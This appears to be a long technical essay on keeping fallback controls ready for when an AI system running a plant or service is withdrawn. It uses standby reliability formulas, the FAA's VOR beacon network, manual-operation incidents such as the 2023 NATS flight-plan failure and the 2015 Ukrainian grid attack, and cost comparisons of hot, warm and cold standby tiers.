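Once started, the fallback must keep running. Reliability engineers multiply the failure rate by the duration of the task to get a number, L. A diesel generator that fails at the rate in the table would have an L of about 0.52 over the 19 days that Anthropic's Fable model was unavailable. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since most test runs last only a few hours, but it shows that an L of 0.5 is realistic.

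One unit with a constant failure rate survives the whole period with probability e^(−L). Adding a second, identical unit helps, and how much it helps depends on whether it runs alongside the first or stays idle until the first fails.

In hot standby, both units run from the beginning. The service fails only if both of them do, which has probability (1 − e^(−L))². The chance of survival is therefore

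1 − (1 − e^(−L))² = 2e^(−L) − e^(−2L)

In cold standby, the second unit waits until the first one fails, starts with probability p, and runs for the time that is left. If the first unit fails at time s out of a total D, the two units together must run for exactly s + (D − s) = D, so the chance that they cover the period is the same whenever the change takes place. Adding up all the possible moments gives pLe^(−L). With the chance that the first unit never fails, the total is

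e^(−L)(1 + pL)

| Arrangement | Chance of lasting the period at L = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| One unit alone | 0.607 |
| Two units, hot standby | 0.845 |
| Two units, cold standby, certain to start (p = 1) | 0.910 |
| Two units, cold standby, p = 0.7 | 0.819 |

If the spare always starts, cold standby is better than hot because the spare does not wear while it waits. At this L, the two are equal when the start probability is about 0.79, so cold standby is worse if the spare starts only 70% of the time. Both formulas assume instant switching, no repairs and independent failures, and they ignore any service lost while the cold unit starts.

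In the two-unit formulas, the first unit keeps working until it breaks, so the cold spare may have only a few days left to cover. A withdrawn AI is unavailable from the start, so a single fallback has to last the full period alone. The probability that it does is e^(−L) if it is already running and pe^(−L) if it has to start first. With L = 0.5 and p = 0.7, these probabilities are 0.607 and 0.425. The two-unit formulas become useful again if the plant has two fallbacks, such as an old controller in service and an identical one in the stockroom.

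### What ages while it waits

The cold standby formula makes the usual assumption that a spare does not age while idle. This is nearly true of a sealed steel part on a dry shelf, but not of most of what an old control system needs.

Old software can stop working even if not a byte of it has changed. The controller may store its program in a file that only a 20-year-old laptop can open, or use a security certificate that expires. Its program may refer to a sensor by a name that engineers changed last year. Spare parts also deteriorate as batteries discharge, rubber seals harden and the liquid in some capacitors dries out. A plant with three spare circuit boards from the same batch may find that all three have deteriorated.

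A software licence works until its expiry date and then stops, or it fails on the day the supplier shuts down the server that checks it. Averages like the 0.2 faults a year above aren't useful for this kind of fault, but operators can prevent it by recording expiry dates and writing to the supplier. Documents become wrong whenever someone alters the plant and forgets to update the drawings. The people who could spot the mistake lose their skills through lack of practice, or retire.

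The fallback may need the hardware, the software, the licence, the drawings and at least one knowledgeable person all at the same time. If each is available with a probability of 95% and their problems are independent, the fallback would start with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Testing only the hardware would give an estimate of 95%.

Engineers can avoid some of this ageing by storing a complete copy of the old software with a computer that can run it. They can check the copy by rebuilding the controller from it. This is a more useful test than switching on a controller that already contains its program, because it also tests the licence, the documents and the person following them.

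### The radio beacons kept for a loss of satellite navigation

Before satellite navigation, aircraft in the United States flew between ground radio beacons called very high frequency omnidirectional ranges (VORs), which show a pilot the aircraft's bearing from the station. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now relies mainly on the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS), but it has kept a reduced national network of VORs in case aircraft lose the satellite signal.

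The FAA decided what service the fallback had to provide and kept the beacons needed for it, rather than all of them. *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen)* (2016) sets out the rule for the 48 contiguous states. Beacons must provide coverage at and above 5,000 feet over the ground, and an aircraft anywhere must be within 100 nautical miles (185 km) of an airport where it can land by instruments without GPS. The agency also kept most beacons in the western mountains, and those that serve ocean arrivals or the armed forces.

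This specifies exactly how much capability remains after a failure. A pilot who loses GPS can still reach an airport, though not necessarily the one on the flight plan. A light aircraft flying at 120 knots would take up to 50 minutes to cover the 100 nautical miles, so it also needs enough fuel for that time. Many airliners have a better fallback because they can navigate using separate ground stations that measure distance. Few water or power utility plans specify so exactly what customers would still receive.

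The VOR network was already old when the FAA proposed to shrink it. Flying's *FAA Plans Major Reduction in VOR Coverage* cites FAA figures showing that the network cost $110 million a year and that 80% of its 967 beacons were at the end of their economic service life. AIN's *FAA Plans Cuts to VOR Network* (2012) quotes the agency as saying that spare parts were getting harder to find and that replacing every beacon would cost over $1 billion. Upkeep therefore came to about $114,000 per beacon per year, and replacing the whole network would have cost about as much as nine years of upkeep.

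By April 2026 the agency had switched off 215 of the 303 beacons it planned to, according to *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026). At the old average cost per beacon, this would save about $24 million a year, although shared costs such as training probably don't fall in proportion. More than 700 beacons remained. The agency decided to end the programme early, in July 2026, because of a shortage of money and other priorities.

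The programme had reshaped the network but did not pay to keep it running. Lawrence describes most of the beacons as more than 30 years old and "becoming unsustainable", with no contract in place to buy new ones. A new design was too expensive to develop, though a 2025 survey found two suppliers with workable products. Other options included repairing some beacons with parts from others, which makes retired beacons useful as a source of parts for a while.

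The fallback also falls short of its own rule. FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026) attributes the remaining gaps to the early end of the programme and to flight checks, in which an aircraft measures the signal in the air. Many beacons were also out of service. The flight checks are a good example of a full test, because a beacon might cover the required area on paper, but only an aircraft could establish that its signal got there.

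At a meeting in April 2026, specialists disagreed about how to warn pilots of gaps in coverage (FAA, 2026). A MITRE representative proposed shading the gaps on charts. One participant replied that most pilots were not concerned about coverage at 5,000 feet. Another feared that pilots would trust a printed chart over the latest notices when coverage changed. The group left the question open, so pilots still had no simple map of where their fallback would not work.

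The beacons transmit all the time and are, by themselves, a hot standby, but an aircraft also needs a beacon receiver to use them. According to the FAA's pilot's manual, private aircraft with a certain type of satellite receiver need not carry beacon equipment, and those without it cannot use the backup network. The manual advises pilots who do have the equipment to stay in practice with it.

A fallback is sometimes needed. According to Lawrence, disturbances in the upper atmosphere left aircraft in the contiguous states and Alaska without a precise satellite landing service for part of the period from 19 to 21 January 2026. Less precise satellite approaches continued to work. The ground-based alternative for precise landings had 1,290 published procedures, about a quarter of the satellite service's 4,985. Its share of passenger traffic is higher than that, because the agency keeps the ground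 equipment where commercial aircraft operate.

### The case against keeping old systems

There is plenty of evidence against keeping old equipment. *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, repeats the office's earlier finding that over 75% of the FAA's 138 air traffic control systems were unsustainable or potentially so. It attributes part of a rise in delays and aviation incidents to ageing technology. Suppliers may also stop supporting equipment that its owner wants to keep. Rocheleau, then the FAA's acting administrator, told Congress that service providers were preparing to discontinue the technology behind the FAA's telecommunications, and asked for $1 billion to replace it faster.

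Most of those systems are in daily use, so their failures disrupt flights at once. An idle fallback does less harm when it breaks, but it can divert money and skilled people from the main system for years without anyone seeing a benefit. A plant owner who believes the old controller works may also take risks with the AI that would be unacceptable without a fallback, and λT ÷ 2 shows how wrong that belief can be after a few years without tests.

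Keeping an old controller connected also gives attackers another way into the plant. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that attackers could intercept or fake the text messages that pilots and air traffic controllers exchange, because of weaknesses in authentication, encryption and protocol design. A false cancellation of a flight's clearance, for example, could delay or endanger the flight. Old industrial controllers often have similar weaknesses and carry out any correctly formatted command, whichever device sends it.

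Disconnecting an idle controller from the network removes most of the risk of attack while it waits, but that protection ends when it takes over. It may then join a network for the first time in years, without the security updates released in the meantime. It may also be taking over because an attacker has just compromised the AI. Wiring the controller separately to a few essential sensors and valves avoids the need to join the network, but it costs more and limits what the controller can operate.

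Replacing old systems is risky too, as their defenders point out. On 13 November 2026, a telecommunications outage halted departures across the United States. *Why the U.S. air traffic control system still relies on an 'antique'* (Rose and Hernandez, 2026) reports that the FAA traced the outage to a fibre-optic upgrade that industry experts considered long overdue. The outage supports keeping an old system until its replacement has proved reliable, but it is a weak argument for keeping the old system indefinitely, since the copper wires would have continued to age.

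Replacements also arrive late. By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 copper lines, but GAO found 11,389 separate project schedules and no master schedule. GAO warned that delays would keep the FAA dependent on outdated systems for longer. A utility that plans to retire its old controller when a new fallback arrives should therefore budget for spare parts until well after the planned retirement date.

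A better argument for keeping old equipment is that it can fail for different reasons from the system it backs up. Jamming GPS does not silence a ground beacon on another frequency, and a flaw in an AI's training does not affect an old controller with fixed rules. But this benefit comes from the equipment's different design, not its age. A new conventional controller would be just as independent of the AI, and its maker would still supply parts and security updates.

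Many plants should probably keep less old equipment and maintain it better. The FAA's beacon policy began this way, with a stated minimum service and the fewest stations that could provide it. But the money for reshaping the network did not cover the upkeep of the stations that remained. An operator who keeps a fallback for an AI could avoid this problem by charging the fallback's tests, parts and training to the AI's budget, so that the cost of keeping it ready appears next to the savings.

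## What happened when operators went back to manual control

A start test can show that a fallback works, but not how much service it would deliver over days or weeks. Some evidence on that comes from four well-documented incidents between 2015 and 2023, in which Ukrainian electricity distributors, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, Ireland's public hospitals and the UK's air traffic control company lost important computer systems and went back to working by hand. Those systems were conventional software, not AI, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about an AI withdrawal. CME's ten-hour trading halt in November 2025 is more recent but provides no such evidence, because the exchange never moved to its backup site.

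### A fast takeover that delivered little

NATS, which controls aircraft over the UK, uses software to convert airlines' flight plans into a format that its controllers' screens can display. On 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a duplicated three-letter code. The software identified Deauville in France as the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. Deauville's code, DVL, also belongs to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass much earlier. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it, and the software shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers.

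A backup computer took over immediately. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software, so it hit the same error on the same flight plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup was a hot standby, and it would probably have coped with a broken circuit board, the kind of failure its designers mainly had in mind.

Staff immediately began typing in flight plans by hand, using seven terminals that normally handle the few plans the software rejects. They could process about 60 plans an hour, or 7.5% of the roughly 800 processed in a typical busy hour. If all seven terminals were in use, each plan took about seven minutes. At that speed, reaching 80% of the normal rate (640 plans an hour) would take about 75 terminals.

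NATS estimated that manual entry at 80% of capacity would need about 200 extra staff on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months, and would cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected more typing errors, which could endanger aircraft. The review panel accepted that such a large manual fallback was not justified. The failure probably cost airlines, passengers and others £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a loss of that size every seven to nine years.

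The service also got worse the longer staff worked by hand. When the software stopped, the system still held flight data for the next four hours. The data went out of date as aircraft changed their routes, speeds and departure times, so staff spent more of their time correcting it for aircraft already in the air. According to NATS, its managers first limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, about 75% of the expected demand. They cut the limit to 60 an hour at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00. The first limit implies an expected demand of about 480 flights an hour, so the last one allowed about 6% of it.

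About 75% of the day's planned flights still operated. Many flew before or after the tightest limits were in force, and NATS exempted 365 flights that it could handle safely. The fallback's degraded capacity was therefore 7.5% measured by flight plans per hour, 6% by permitted flights at the worst moment, and 75% by flights over the whole day. A readiness target has to specify which measure it uses.

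NATS concluded that storing more than four hours of data would bring little or no benefit, because the extra data would be out of date by the time controllers needed it. An AI's last instructions would probably go out of date in a similar way. If a waterworks withdraws an AI but keeps following its 24-hour pumping schedule, the schedule may stop matching the town's demand long before the 24 hours are up.

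Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure. A specialist engineer was on call at home because of the public holiday and did not reach the site until 11:47. A full restart then failed to solve the problem. NATS did not contact the software's supplier for more than four hours. The supplier estimated that it then found a solution within 30 minutes.

NATS lifted the last traffic limits at 18:03, but airlines had already rearranged or cancelled flights. At 20:30 it expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick airport, where about 20 would be normal. The resulting backlog disrupted passengers for the rest of the week, long after NATS had its software back.

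### A slow takeover that lasted for months

After a cyberattack in December 2015, Ukrainian crews restored electricity within hours but kept operating their networks manually for more than two months. On 23 December, attackers used stolen passwords to enter the control systems of three electricity distributors and open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect parts of the grid. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) counts more than 50 substations and about 225,000 customers without power. At two of the companies, operators watched cursors move across their screens as the attackers opened the breakers.

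The attackers also tried to delay the recovery. According to Sobczak and Behr's *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (2016), they wiped computers, flooded a call centre with phone calls and cut off the backup power at one control centre. They also corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) explains that, as a result, operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had recovered their computers.

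The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis from a cybersecurity training institute, puts the restoration time at three to six hours. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had reconnected its 80,000 customers by 18:56, about 3 hours and 20 minutes after its outage began.

Remote control took far longer to return. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies were still operating the substations by hand more than two months later. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on interviews with company staff, describes all three companies as running under "constrained operations" after the power was back. This left them with fewer ways to respond if something else went wrong.

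None of these accounts gives staff numbers, but a rough estimate shows why the first evening and the following months needed different staffing. If a crew needed an hour to reach each substation and close its breakers, nine crews could have covered 50 substations in six hours. Posting one person at every substation around the clock would then have taken about 260 people, or 5.2 per post. Using travelling crews instead would have taken fewer people, but they would have responded more slowly to the next fault.

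Mild weather also helped customers. Sobczak and Behr report daytime highs above 10 °C across much of the country, in a month when Kyiv averages about −2 °C. The same six-hour switchover would have been more dangerous in normal December cold.

SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their networks manually. It also notes that power companies often lose their control-room software without any customer losing electricity, because the breakers stay as they are until somebody moves them. The attackers caused the Ukrainian blackout by taking over the control systems and using them to open the breakers. If an AI only supervises a network and an operator withdraws it before it makes a mistake, the power would probably stay on, and the fallback would have to handle later changes in demand and equipment faults.

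### Working equipment without the information to use it

Norsk Hydro's machines mostly survived the ransomware attack of 19 March 2019, but some of its staff no longer knew what to make. Ransomware encrypts files so attackers can demand payment to unlock them. By 4 a.m., lines had stopped at some of the company's 170 plants and other plants were already changing to manual operation, according to Briggs's article for Microsoft, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (2019).

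After the 2019 ransomware attack, Norsk Hydro shut down all its servers and network links. Most factories could carry on because production did not depend directly on the shared computer system, according to *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an article from Havtil, the Norwegian regulator for offshore safety. BusinessLive's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019) reported that the smelters kept running with manual processes, while the company shut several automated product lines. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* describes output as close to normal in four of the company's five business areas, though only with labour-intensive workarounds.

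The fifth area, Extruded Solutions, had much more trouble. It makes products by pushing aluminium through shaped tools called dies, of which it has more than 50,000. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, employees normally use software to find out which die to take from the shelf. Without that software or the customers' orders, technicians had working machines but didn't know what to produce. Employees phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to personal email accounts. One plant then printed the orders using old computers it had kept in storage.

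Output recovered as this information came back. BTW Media reports that Extruded Solutions was running at about 50% of normal capacity on 21 March, two days after the attack. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) reports 70–80% for most of the division, but production in one unit, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill. That unit restarted the next day. By 5 April, it was at about 75% and the rest of the division was at about 90%, still with many workarounds (Norsk Hydro, 2019).

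The company estimated the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner. It does not appear to have published how many extra hours people worked, but its finance chief told Computer Weekly that keeping production near normal took "a lot of extra effort from all our personnel".

Sales figures are a poor measure of how well the manual fallback worked. According to Norsk Hydro's *Operational and market update first quarter 2019* (2019), Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the quarter, 8% less than a year earlier. But the attack affected only the last 13 days of the quarter, and the division was already prioritizing value over volume, so some of the drop would probably have happened without the attack.

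Printed copies of the orders and production recipes would have helped from the first morning. A plant that printed them every night would lose at most one day's changes. After an AI withdrawal, operators might similarly need the latest demand forecast, the current target for each piece of equipment and any temporary limits the AI was applying. If this information is stored only on the AI supplier's servers, the plant could be unable to run properly even with working valves and a full crew.

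In May 2021, ransomware hit Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health service. According to HHS, the US health department, the attack encrypted 80% of the organisation's computer systems and cut staff off from diagnostics and medical records. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy.

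That number does not measure how much care the hospitals still provided, because a hospital that cancelled a few appointments counts the same as one that closed a department. Paper also works better for some tasks than others. A doctor can write a prescription by hand, but radiotherapy depends on precise digital treatment plans, so an average for a whole hospital could look acceptable even if some patients received no treatment.

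The Health Service Executive had almost no documented plans for recovering its computers from an attack on this scale. Resolving the attack and restoring service took 130 days, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). Systems came back in stages, so most hospitals probably did not work on paper for the full period, but their fallback had to last far longer than a plan for a brief outage would cover.

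### Whether the tiers would have predicted the results

The tiers in the table below are inferred from what each fallback needed before it could start. None of the operators published a start probability, so the column for it shows only what happened on the day.

| Incident and fallback | Tier | Switchover time | Start probability | Degraded capacity | Endurance | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
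| UK flight plans, backup computer | Hot | Seconds | Not published; failed | None | Under 20 seconds | None |
| UK flight plans, manual entry | Hot | Began at once | Not published; worked | 7.5% of normal processing | About 6 hours, under tightening limits | None that day; about 200 to reach 80% |
| Ukrainian electricity, crews at substations | Warm | 3 to 6 hours | Not published; worked | All customers reconnected, with limited control | Over 2 months | Not published |
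| Norsk Hydro, four business areas | Warm | Began overnight; finish not published | Not published; worked | Close to normal | At least 9 days | Not published |
| Norsk Hydro, Extruded Solutions | Warm | Not published | Not published; worked in part | About 50% after 2 days; about 90% after 17, except one unit | At least 17 days | Not published |
| Irish hospitals, paper records | Warm | Not published | Not published; worked in part | Not published; 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services | Up to 130 days | Not published |

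The labels fit the switchover times reasonably well. Both hot fallbacks started at once, while the Ukrainian crews had to travel and took hours. But this is weak evidence for the tiers, because anyone who labels a fallback after an incident already knows how fast it was. The Irish case is also hard to classify, because having staff and paper on site suggests warm standby, but a ward that had to invent its forms that morning was closer to cold standby.

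The standby labels were much less useful for predicting service. One hot fallback delivered nothing and the other 7.5%, while the warm ones ranged from a standstill to nearly normal output. Norsk Hydro's divisions lost the same computer system on the same night, but their results differed widely because only some could work without customer orders. A planner could have learned this in advance by asking each plant what information it needed to run, but not from its standby tier.

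A short calculation shows when a slow fallback overtakes a fast one. Suppose that the fast one starts at once with capacity c₁, and the slow one starts after a delay s with a larger capacity c₂. Over an outage of length D, they deliver c₁D and c₂(D − s) respectively. The totals are equal when

D = s × c₂ ÷ (c₂ − c₁)

If the fast fallback delivers 7.5% of normal service (c₁, the UK figure) and the slow one delivers full service (c₂) after six hours (s, the Ukrainian maximum), the slow one will have delivered more service in total after about 6.5 hours. Over the 19 days that Anthropic's Fable model was unavailable, the fast fallback would deliver the equivalent of 1.4 days of normal service and the slow one 18.75.

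Air traffic and electricity are not interchangeable, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. The total also ignores the time budget, and six hours without any control would be unacceptable for aircraft already in the air. NATS reported no safety incidents caused by the failure. Its manual fallback kept aircraft safe, but it was a poor substitute for the software in running a normal day's traffic, and people waiting to fly bore the disruption.

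The endurance figures are uncertain because none of the accounts describes manual work ending when people or supplies gave out. The fallbacks might have lasted longer, though some might have been close to their limit. NATS had cut the maximum to 30 flights an hour by the time automatic processing resumed, and Havtil reports that Hydro would have found it difficult to keep its factories running for long without their support systems.

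Four incidents are also not enough to establish a start probability. Manual work provided at least some service in all four, but even if they were a random sample, a fallback with a start probability of only 47% would succeed four times in a row about 5% of the time. They are not a random sample, because companies that recover well have more reason to publish their experience, and a small waterworks that struggled for a week might never attract an official inquiry.

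### What carries over to an AI withdrawal

Some of these operators also withdrew systems deliberately. Norsk Hydro shut down its own servers and network links, and the Ukrainian companies took their control systems offline after the attack. Sobczak and Behr write that the Ukrainian companies then spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks enough to go back. An operator who withdraws an AI because they doubt its behaviour would be in a similar position. The system might still run, but nobody would be willing to use it until someone showed it was safe.

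Whatever kind of software an operator withdrew, crews would still have to drive to substations, typing a flight plan would still take minutes, and a factory would still need its orders. Planners can therefore use these incidents to find weaknesses in a fallback, such as a single telephone system or records that staff cannot reach. The percentages apply less well to other cases because they depend on the number of terminals, the distance to the substations and what each plant was making.

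A planned AI withdrawal might be easier than any of these incidents. The Ukrainian operators had to recover while an attacker was destroying their equipment. If an operator withdraws a working AI with a few days' notice, the phones, sensors and control-room screens should still work, and staff may be able to close breakers remotely. The AI may also have been only a layer on top of conventional controllers that keep running, in which case the closest comparison would be Hydro's four less affected business areas.

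In other ways, withdrawal could be harder to handle than these incidents. NATS was waiting for engineers to repair its software. It considered keeping specialists on site at all times, which it estimated would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. More engineers could shorten a technical fault, but they could not end a legal order or bring back a product that a supplier had retired. The fallback might then become the permanent way of running the process. Staff who have watched an AI for years may also have lost manual skills that the crews in these incidents still had.

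The most important difference is that an AI may have changed how the process runs, which can reduce both the service a fallback delivers and the time it has to take over. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts. An AI that rearranges the network every few minutes might safely run the line at 95 megawatts, because it can move load elsewhere as soon as demand rises. A crew that needs hours to make the same change might have to keep the line at 80 megawatts to leave room for the evening peak. Even a crew that made no mistakes could supply only 80 ÷ 95, or 84%, of the load the line carried under the AI.

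The Ukrainian crews could reconnect every customer, presumably because the network could carry its normal load without constant adjustment. A network that depended on an AI's adjustments might have to leave some customers disconnected, even with the same breakers and the same number of staff. The 2015 recovery could therefore make manual operation look more effective than it would be after several years of AI control.

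Scheduled hours without the AI can reveal this problem, but only if the drill starts with the system in the state the AI normally leaves it in. If the crew first fills the reservoir or reduces the load on the lines, the drill will test them on an easier system than the one they would take over.

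## Choosing a tier: costs, probabilities and shared failures

A faster or more dependable fallback costs more to keep ready, and the operator pays for it every year, including the years when nobody withdraws the AI. Whether the money is well spent depends on how often withdrawals happen and how much each one costs:

yearly cost = readiness cost + (withdrawals per year × expected loss per withdrawal)

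The readiness cost covers equipment, staff, tests and parts. The expected loss is the average of the losses from withdrawals in which the fallback works and those in which it fails, weighted by the probability that the fallback starts.

### What each tier costs

A hypothetical plant can go without a controller for four hours at no cost, because its customers can draw on stored product. Each later hour costs €100,000. If the fallback fails, the plant has no controller for 240 hours and loses (240 − 4) × €100,000, or €23.6 million. These figures and those in the table are invented.

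| Tier | Readiness cost per year | Switchover time | Start probability | Expected loss per withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | €900,000 | None | 99% | €0.24 million |
| Warm | €250,000 | 6 hours | 95% | €1.37 million |
| Cold | €50,000 | 72 hours | 70% | €11.84 million |

When the warm fallback works, the plant pays for two hours, or €0.2 million. The average is therefore 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 23.6, or €1.37 million. Adding the readiness cost gives the yearly totals:

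| Frequency of withdrawal | Hot | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | €902,000 | €264,000 | €168,000 |
| Once in 10 years | €924,000 | €387,000 | €1,234,000 |
| Once a year | €1,136,000 | €1,620,000 | €11,890,000 |

Moving from cold to warm adds €200,000 a year and saves €10.47 million per withdrawal, so it pays if withdrawals happen more often than once in 52 years. Moving from warm to hot adds €650,000 a year and saves only €1.13 million per withdrawal, so it pays if they happen more often than once in 1.7 years. Warm standby is the cheapest tier between those two frequencies. The range is so wide that a rough estimate of the frequency may be enough to choose a tier.

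Reliability matters more than speed for the warm fallback. Of its €1.37 million expected loss, €1.18 million comes from the 5% of cases in which it fails. Making it instant would save only €0.19 million, while raising its start probability to 99% would save about €0.94 million. If the plant expects one withdrawal in ten years, that improvement is worth about €94,000 a year, which it could spend on more frequent tests. For the cold fallback, speed and reliability both matter. Cutting its switchover time to 6 hours would save €4.6 million per withdrawal, and raising its start probability to 95% would save €4.2 million.

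The choice of tier can also change how often staff withdraw the AI. Suppose they see a strange reading and think there is a 5% chance that the AI is about to cause a €10 million accident. Leaving it in control has an expected cost of €0.5 million. Withdrawing it costs €0.24 million with the hot fallback and €1.37 million with the warm one, so on cost alone, staff would withdraw it only if they had the hot fallback. A poor fallback therefore gives staff a financial reason to keep running an AI they distrust. The plant may then record few withdrawals, which makes a better fallback look unnecessary.

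### Reduced output and long withdrawals

The example so far assumes that each fallback delivers full service once it starts. To include reduced output, let s be the switchover time in hours, c the degraded capacity and D the length of the withdrawal. If the stored product is worth four hours of normal output, a fallback that starts and keeps running loses this many hours of service:

s + (1 − c)(D − s) − 4

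The Fable withdrawal lasted 19 days (456 hours). In a withdrawal of that length, a hot fallback that delivers 60% of normal service would lose 178 hours of service, or €17.8 million. A warm one at 90% would lose €4.7 million, and a cold one at full service €6.8 million. The hot fallback would cost the most to keep ready and lose the most in use, so even frequent 19-day withdrawals could not justify it. In a ten-hour withdrawal, however, it would lose nothing, because the stored product would cover the missing 40%.

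A fallback that starts successfully can still leave large losses if it cannot run for long enough. Suppose the warm fallback at 90% runs for ten days before its crew is exhausted, and nothing replaces it for the rest of the 19 days. The loss rises from €4.7 million to €23.6 million, the same as for a failed start in the original example. A ten-hour drill would not have revealed this lack of endurance.

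### When expected cost is a poor guide

The average loss is the same for a 1% chance of losing €100 million as for a certain loss of €1 million. A large company might treat the two as equal for lost production, but a small utility that the larger loss would bankrupt should not, and the comparison is even less suitable for deaths. It is safer to apply the time budget first, ruling out any fallback that would take over too late to prevent serious harm, and then compare the costs of the rest. If exceeding the plant's four hours meant a burst tank instead of unhappy customers, the six-hour fallback would be unacceptable however cheap it was. The operator may also want to set a minimum start probability, since a fast fallback that often fails would not protect people.

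The cheapest tier also depends on whose losses the operator counts. After the UK flight-planning failure of 2023, airlines and passengers bore much of the cost. If only a tenth of the example's hourly loss fell on the plant's owner, cold standby would be the owner's cheapest choice unless withdrawals happened more than about once every five years. For society as a whole, it would be cheapest only if they happened less than once every 52 years.

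Nobody has a long enough record of AI withdrawals to estimate their frequency well. If withdrawals occurred at random once a year on average, a plant would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of going three years without one. Three years without a withdrawal are therefore compatible with rates from almost zero to about one a year, and each of the three tiers is cheapest somewhere in that range.

An operator who cannot estimate the frequency can compare how much more each tier could cost than the cheapest one. For frequencies from once a century to once a year, the extra cost is at most €484,000 a year for warm standby, €734,000 for hot and €10.8 million for cold. This favours warm standby, although a different range of frequencies could change the result.

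### The AI Resilience Framework

Shelby takes another approach to choosing a tier in the AI Resilience Framework, a method for deciding how much protection a UK financial firm needs against losing each AI system it uses. Applying it to a power station or waterworks is therefore an extrapolation. The framework classifies each use of AI by criticality (how badly its loss would damage an important service) and substitutability (how easily the firm could keep the service going without it).

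Substitutability has three classes. A use of AI is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could go back to a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules, within the disruption that the firm can tolerate. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback. Combined with high or low criticality, these classes give four tiers:

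| Tier | Use of AI | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Inform the board, plan for the provider's exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Not critical, but irreducible | Contain it and check that it does not become critical |
| 4 | Not critical and substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

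These tiers rank the firm's dependence on an AI, while hot, warm and cold describe the fallback. A firm can use the framework to identify which AI systems need a rehearsed fallback, and the cost model to help decide how fast and reliable that fallback should be. The same equipment can fall into different classes depending on how much disruption the service can tolerate. A six-hour manual fallback makes an AI degradable if the service can tolerate eight hours of disruption, but irreducible if the limit is four hours and nothing else can replace the AI.

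Shelby warns about "fictional" fallbacks, which exist in a document but lack the staff, skills or practice to work. For example, a bank might use an AI assistant to answer customers and keep a staffed call centre as the fallback. If the bank then cuts the call centre to save money, the assistant moves from Tier 2 towards Tier 1, even though the AI is unchanged. In another example, a firm replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. It can keep the old rules up to date as a fallback, or discard them and have no fallback. A plant faces the same choice when it replaces a conventional controller.

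In the cost model, a warm fallback that doesn't work costs far more than the plant's accounts show. Suppose the accounts list the fallback at €387,000 a year, based on one withdrawal in ten years. If it cannot start, each withdrawal loses €23.6 million and the true average cost is €2.61 million a year, including €250,000 spent on readiness that the plant doesn't get.

Shelby also asks firms to decide in advance how inaccurate an AI's output may become before they treat it as failed. A strict limit detects a drifting model sooner, but it probably triggers more withdrawals, including unnecessary ones. In the invented example, a limit that triggered one withdrawal a year would make hot standby the cheapest option.

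The framework has no numbers of its own for start probability or capacity, and it has only two levels of criticality. Shelby acknowledges this and suggests that future work develop a numerical score for how much effort and time substitution takes. Until such a score exists, two managers could reasonably put the same AI in different tiers.

### How power grids buy several speeds of readiness

Electricity grid operators pay for several tiers of reserve at once, because the fastest is too expensive to buy for every need and the slowest would arrive too late for some. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, buys the services in the table. The prices come from the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor. The totals come from the monitor's presentation to PJM members, *2025 Annual State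 of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

| Service | What the provider must do | Average real-time price, 2025 | Total cost, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Adjust output continuously to PJM's signal | $55.05 per MW | $309 million |
| Synchronized reserve | Stay connected and respond within 10 minutes | $4.23 per MWh | $151 million |
| Nonsynchronized reserve | Start from offline and respond within 10 minutes | $1.86 per MWh | $16 million |
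| Secondary reserve | Respond in 10 to 30 minutes | Almost always zero | $8 million |
| Black start | Start without outside electricity after a blackout | No hourly price | $51 million |

Together these services cost about $535 million, or 0.8% of the $67 billion cost of PJM's wholesale power. Secondary reserve is almost free because PJM has over 20,000 megawatts of it available but needs only about 3,500 megawatts of reserve within 30 minutes. Much of this readiness comes from generators that exist for other reasons. An AI operator could likewise save money by using staff and controllers that the plant already needs.

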